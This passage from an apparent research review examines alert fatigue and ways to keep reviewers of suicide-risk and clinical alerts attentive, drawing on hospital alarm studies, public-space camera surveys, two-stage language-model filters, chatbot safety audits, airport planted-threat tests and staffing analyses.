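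The doctors complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repeated, or that arrived several at a time, but rarely about the total number. This broadly fits the records that Ancker and colleagues analysed. The doctors also described influences that an alert log would not capture. New doctors watched senior colleagues click alerts away and learned to do the same. The problem was worse on night shifts, because one doctor covered several wards, and at the start of a shift, because the doctor did not yet know enough about the patients to respond well.

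Sending an alert to a whole team made each member less likely to act on it. One doctor said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Singh's study of scan results found the same pattern in records, and an alert on a shared screen in a nursing office has the same weakness. Doctors paid more attention to alerts they were personally responsible for, such as those about the medicines a patient takes home. Some said that a mistake made them more careful for a while, but that they then returned to their old habit.

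The study relied on volunteers, three of whom the interviewer already knew. The researchers did not compare the doctors' accounts with what they had clicked, and doctors may underestimate how often they ignore alerts. The findings on repetition and shared responsibility are more credible because they agree with studies of records.

### Cameras in public places

Similar problems arise outside hospitals. Railways, councils and other organisations in the UK use "smart" cameras and sensors to alert staff when somebody may be at risk of suicide in a public place. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces* (Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 108 professionals in this field. The survey ran from July 2023 to January 2024, so it does not cover the latest camera software.

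The participants described 72 examples of technology that organisations had installed, planned or abandoned. Of the 69 examples with information about the response, 55 (80%) relied on a person to respond, usually after a message to a control room. One participant remarked that working out who would respond was harder than organising the cameras. Others pointed out that even a prompt response might come too late.

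False alarms came up in 15 responses. Animals, shadows and moving leaves could set off an alert. At one site, a single system covered a closed footpath and an open one. Staff could not switch off the alarm for the open path, so it alerted them every time somebody walked along it. Another participant reported "multiple false activations leading to apathy in response". This comment describes the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, but it is one professional's impression and does not include a count of missed cases.

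Better software can learn to ignore a fox or a passing train, and one participant said that newer cameras already did this more effectively. The open footpath is a different problem because most people on it are going for a walk, so the software would have to judge their intentions. Joyner and colleagues found little evidence on how well such systems work in practice.

The participants rated the technology's effectiveness in preventing suicide at a median of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 74 for systems designed mainly to prevent suicide and 42 for the others, many of which served mainly to prevent crime. The scores are opinions, and ten of the participants worked for technology or security companies. Even so, the gap suggests that an organisation should not expect a new software rule to turn a crime camera into a good suicide-prevention system.

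### The strain on people who answer alerts

Three of Joyner's participants worried about how staff would cope if they witnessed a suicide on screen. Someone in a control room may see the danger but be unable to get there in time. This strain differs from the frustration of too many false alarms, and reducing the number of alerts would not remove it. Reviewers of chatbot conversations may face something similar when they read a message from someone who then does not answer the phone.

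The Australian doctors described a milder strain from routine alerts. They felt annoyed, and guilty at giving patients less than their full attention, and said that alerts could add to burnout. Newton and colleagues suggest that dismissing alerts quickly may protect doctors from overload. If so, a manager who forbids quick dismissals could make staff more exhausted, unless the service also removes some alerts or gives staff more time.

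Neither study measured how many people left their jobs because of this work. A service could begin to find out by tracking sickness absence and resignations among reviewers, the number of alerts each person handles, and how many of those alerts involve serious harm. It would need to compare reviewers with colleagues in similar roles, because mental-health staff also leave for reasons unrelated to alerts, such as pay and night shifts.

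## Tests of ways to cut alert load and keep reviewers attentive

To reduce the strain on reviewers or the number of cases they miss, a service can send fewer alerts, sort them better, answer some automatically, check the reviewers' work or change the staffing. Researchers have tried few of these measures with mental-health patients. They have tested automatic crisis messages with adults who have suicidal thoughts, and audited a two-stage filter in a mental-health chatbot. Most of the evidence on removing alerts comes from intensive care, and most on planted test cases and breaks comes from airports.

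### Removing low-value alerts

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units tested whether doctors do better when software warns them only about high-risk drug combinations. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues describe the trial in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units switched from a system that also flagged lower-risk combinations, in random order, between September 2018 and September 2019. Across 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12% after adjustment (95% interval 5% to 18%). Patients also left intensive care sooner, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German.

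Only five of the nine units had used such alerts before. Those five lost their low-value alerts, while the other four presumably went from no alerts to a few high-value ones, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all. The main outcome counted only high-risk combinations, so it would miss any harm from combinations that no longer raised an alert.

No one can tell in advance which of the people who score 1 on item 9 of the PHQ-9 will go on to harm themselves, whereas a pharmacist can list the dangerous drug pairs. A service that raises its alert threshold to 2 will therefore miss some true cases as well as removing false alarms, and it needs to count the true cases it misses.

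Some hospital projects have tried to reduce alarms without making care less safe. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, set out to halve the brief oxygen alarms on a ward for newborn babies, from 14 to 7 per patient-hour. They also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed within the target range, to check whether fewer alarms led to worse care. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that another project adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15%, which cut alarms that needed no action by 43% "without compromising patient safety". A mental-health service could run a similar check by following the people who would have triggered an alert under its old rule and counting how many later had a crisis.

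Hospitals can also delay an alarm briefly to see whether the problem corrects itself. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* explains that a patient's oxygen level can dip below the usual limit and recover within seconds without treatment. A longer delay would remove many of the bathroom alerts on a psychiatric ward, but a patient in danger would wait longer for help. A written message about suicide doesn't correct itself, so a delay would only postpone the response.

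Changing alarm settings may not be enough to restore attention. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings on heart monitors in an intensive-care unit and gave the nurses standard training. They concluded that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that a manual on managing alarms raised the share of alarms that intensive-care nurses answered effectively from 38.9% to 46.9%. An effective answer meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then acting or telling a doctor. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or delayed answering more than half the alarms.

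### Suppressing repeats

Most of the flags in the Kaiser Permanente calculation and in REACH VET were repeats, and Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Suppressing repeats should therefore save a lot of work, but there is little direct evidence on whether it is safe.

Coppersmith and colleagues tested ResourceBot, an automated tool that appeared at most once a day to limit the burden on participants, who received six surveys a day. This simple rule could fail when someone's risk rose during the day. Someone who rated their intent to act at 2 out of 10 in the morning and 9 in the evening would have seen the tool only in the morning.

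A safer rule would hold back a repeat alert only if the person's answer was no worse than last time. It would still let through some noise, because ratings of suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within a day. A service could instead add each repeat to the person's existing case and show the reviewer how many there have been. No mental-health service appears to have trialled either approach.

### Urgency tiers and staff capacity

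Sorting alerts into tiers lets reviewers start with the most urgent, but software has trouble identifying the middle tier. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested language models on patients' questions, using categories that included self-care, urgent review by a clinician and emergency. Even the best set-ups misclassified a substantial share of the questions, and their classification of urgent-review cases was unreliable. In a mental-health service, the urgent-review category would include people who need a call the same day but not an ambulance.

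The paper recommends that people check every urgent or emergency label and every case on which the models disagree. Cases that several models agree are suitable for self-care might eventually skip review if someone audits them. This would save less work than full automation, and a larger share of the remaining queue would be ambiguous cases, which take longer and tire reviewers more.

A service can also set its alert threshold by the number of reviews it can manage. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a study of language models for a helpline, recommends telling staff roughly how many extra reviews to expect per week before they start using a model. It also recommends testing the model on consecutive calls as they arrive, since a selected sample of old calls could give a misleading estimate. For example, a team with ten hours a week for 15-minute reviews can handle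 40 alerts a week, so it could run the model silently for a month and choose the threshold that produces about that many.

The fortnightly list of 25 patients in Birmingham and the top 0.1% rule in REACH VET both apply this idea in mental-health care, but neither evaluation compared different list lengths. A capacity-based threshold is dangerous because a cut in staff raises the level of risk at which a patient gets attention, without anyone deciding that it should. Managers should therefore see an estimate of the additional missed cases each time the threshold moves.

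### How a second filter can hide cases

Some services add a second automated check between the first alert and the reviewer. The first stage is sensitive and produces many false alerts, and the second removes those it classifies as false. If both stages must flag a message before a person sees it, the second stage cannot recover true cases that the first missed, and the reviewer will not see any true cases that the second stage wrongly removes.

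Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, measured how many cases disappear this way. They used 2,000 text messages that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, sent to a clinical network between January 2023 and November 2025. Three doctors read each message and found a hazard in 165 (8.25%). The hazards included mental-health symptoms, drug use, heart problems and complications of pregnancy. The researchers compared 13 tools and all 156 ordered pairs of them.

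The table gives results per 1,000 messages, of which 82.5 contained a hazard. The simple screen is a statistical model based on the words in the message. The alert count in the second row is calculated from the reported error rates.

| Arrangement | Messages sent to a reviewer | Hazards among them | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple screen | 913 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Simple screen, then Claude Opus 4.7 | About 139 | 24 | 58.5 |
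| Simple screen with a higher threshold | 729 | 70.5 | 12 |
| At least two of the 13 tools flag the message | 878 | 77.5 | 5 |

Adding Claude as a second filter would remove about 85% of the reviewers' work, but also 70% of the hazards they would otherwise have seen. This would look like an improvement to the reviewers, because the share of alerts that were true would rise from 9% to 17%. They would have no way of knowing about the 56 hazards per 1,000 messages that the second filter had discarded.

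The two arrangements in the last rows met the researchers' minimum sensitivity of 80%, but they did little to separate hazardous messages from the rest. A reviewer who read a random 72.9% of the messages would find 72.9% of the hazards, while the screen that forwards the same number catches 85.5%. A clinic with enough staff to follow either arrangement might do almost as well by reading everything.

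Tests on invented cases would have greatly overstated how well the language models detect hazards in real messages. On 41 scenarios written by doctors, Claude detected 81.5% of hazards and GPT-5.5 detected 85.2%, but on the real messages they detected 29.7% and 32.1%. Basu and colleagues suggest that patients' informal language explains part of the gap. The models also saw each message without the rest of the conversation, and a newer model or one with more context could do better. Sona's classifier uses the same version of Claude but reads whole transcripts and looks for a narrower set of risks, so these figures do not show how many cases it misses.

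*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, a study closer to suicide risk, found a similar problem. A word list first flagged 8,247 entries that teenagers had typed on their phones. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was then used to pick out entries that sincerely described the writer's own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It found 65% of them, and only 34% of its selections were right. Even so, the number of entries that passed both stages distinguished teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from other psychiatric patients better than the word list alone did. Such a filter can help compare groups, but this one missed about a third of the messages that somebody should read.

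### Auditing what the software discards

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, also uses two stages. A fast model flags possible mentions of suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks them. If the second model confirms a flag, the user sees a banner with crisis resources instead of staff receiving an alert. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked what the system missed in 20,000 real conversations. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI.

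Another language model checked every conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then read the 344 conversations in which this model detected a possible risk but the two-stage system had raised no flag. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot had given crisis resources in its own reply. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts.

The company reports an overall failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations, where a failure means that the user received no crisis resources. The rate doesn't measure whether anyone used those resources. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the conversations, and excluding these raises the rate to 0.56%, which is still low. The two-stage system alone did much less well. It flagged 456 of the 800 conversations, so even if every flag was right, it found only about 85% of the 536 possible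 true cases.

The method is efficient because almost one in four of the conversations that the psychologists read was a missed case, compared with about one in 250 expected in a random sample of all conversations. However, the psychologists never see cases that both the system and the second model overlook, so Stamatis and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. A service could estimate how many such cases remain by having psychologists also read a few hundred conversations that no software had flagged.

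One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user used it again later, the two-stage system did not recognise it, but the chatbot did and offered crisis resources. A second filter that is given only part of a conversation can discard a message whose meaning depends on the rest.

### Automatic help without waiting for staff

Some services may want to send crisis resources automatically to people in lower risk tiers and keep staff calls for those in higher tiers. The two-week ResourceBot study came close to testing this, because its consent form stated that nobody was watching participants' answers.

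Coppersmith and colleagues first set the tool to appear at intent ratings above 3 out of 10, but in a pilot with eight people it appeared only twice in 369 surveys. They lowered the threshold to above 1 so that more people would try the tool. Even with the lower threshold, 89 of the 181 uses that the researchers could match to a recent rating followed one they classed as high.

Researchers sent participants a follow-up survey an hour after each use, and none of the 165 completed surveys reported contact with a crisis service. Participants who had phoned a crisis line before the study had rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.1 out of 5, so a clearer message might not have changed their minds. Some people could have sought help later, but the daily surveys recorded only three uses of any crisis resource, including one call to a crisis line.

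The study was small and had no control group, so it cannot show that such tools never work. Participants' intent ratings did not fall over the two weeks, so there was no sign that they began to hide their thoughts to avoid the tool, but they were anonymous and knew that nobody would phone.

*Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, which offers guidance for studies that survey people repeatedly, recommends that staff contact participants only when there are signs of imminent risk, such as a recent plan or an intent rating of 8 or more. Automated resources are one option for everyone else. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly reported whether young chatbot users go on to use the crisis resources they are offered. A service that sends automatic messages should therefore leave the alert open until it knows what happened next, so that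 its records don't show a completed response for someone nobody has helped.

### Planted test cases

Many airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals the test, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The tests measure each screener's detection rate and make targets less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss them.

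Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners with better scores were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But a score became reasonably reliable only after about 100 tests. Reliability here is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill, and 100 tests gave a value of about 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it rises with more tests:

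new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Buser and colleagues cite advice that decisions about an individual, such as requiring extra training, need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, a manager would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9.

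If a mental-health reviewer handled 20 alerts a shift and one in 30 was planted as a test, completing 100 tests would take 150 shifts. Planted cases would therefore be more useful for measuring a whole team, or comparing day and night shifts, than for judging individuals.

The method would also need to change so that the software reveals the test before the reviewer phones anyone. It should include harmless planted cases too, because a reviewer who treats every alert as an emergency would score well on detection rate alone. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and reviewers might similarly learn to recognise invented patients by their thin records. Tests also take time from real patients. They could feel like a trap, so managers should tell staff in advance that some cases will be planted. There seems to be no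 published trial of planted cases among reviewers of suicide-risk alerts.

### Second readings, dismissed alerts and open records

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if they read the case independently. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third settled the other 11. When agreement is that high, reading every case twice changes few decisions and nearly doubles the work. However, the psychologists decided only whether a conversation mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and reviewers may disagree more often about whether to phone someone. Reviewers may also take less care if they know a colleague will read the same case, as may have happened in Singh's study when two clinicians received the same alert. A service could limit both the extra work and the loss of care by giving a random sample of cases to a second reader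 who cannot see the first decision.

Services should audit a separate sample of dismissed alerts. In intensive care, staff override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions, and about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. At these rates, staff would be right to dismiss about 756 of every 1,000 warnings and wrong to dismiss about 144. A target for fewer dismissals would penalise both kinds, whereas managers can use an audit that separates them to decide which alerts to remove and which mistakes to discuss with staff.

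Some services, including Sona, keep an alert open until someone records an outcome. But a complete record may describe only unanswered calls or, like the false observation records in Essex, a check that staff never made. A required field can also encourage reviewers to choose the answer that closes the case fastest. An auditor should compare a sample of entries with evidence that the reviewer did not write, such as phone logs or the person's own account.

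### Breaks, workload and shared teams

European airports allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory study in which screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless items over the hour, although screeners changed how readily they reported a threat. The breaks made no difference to detection.

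In a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour, the detection rate fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes an earlier airport study that found a decline after just ten minutes when workload was high. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. These results suggest that limiting alerts per hour may protect reviewers' attention better than a fixed break, although reading a patient's record is very different from checking an image of a bag.

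Hospital nurses also respond more slowly when they have more to do. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in which nurses with one patient answered monitor alarms in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than one. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. But nurses answered alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, so part of the delay on other alarms was probably due to sensible prioritising. The study did not assign nurses to shorter shifts, so it cannot show how much time limiting shift length would save.

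Sharing reviewers between clinics reduces delays without adding staff. In the earlier staffing example, if two clinics with two reviewers each merged their queues, the share of reviews started within ten minutes would rise from 54% to 74%. With four such clinics, it would reach about 91%. The calculation assumes that any reviewer can take any case equally well. But a reviewer from another clinic may not know the patient, and patients may be less willing to answer a stranger's call.

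A dedicated team gives reviewers protected time to check alerts, without the competing tasks that participants had in Manzey's experiments. Cerebral used such a team, and the Rhythms study used one outside office hours, but neither study compared its team with ordinary clinicians who fitted alerts around appointments. A team that handles only alerts could become bored on quiet days and exhausted by distressing cases on busy ones. A health system with several clinics could test this by moving the clinics to a shared team in random order, the design the Dutch hospitals used for their drug alerts. It could then measure how many patients staff reach and how many planted cases they catch.
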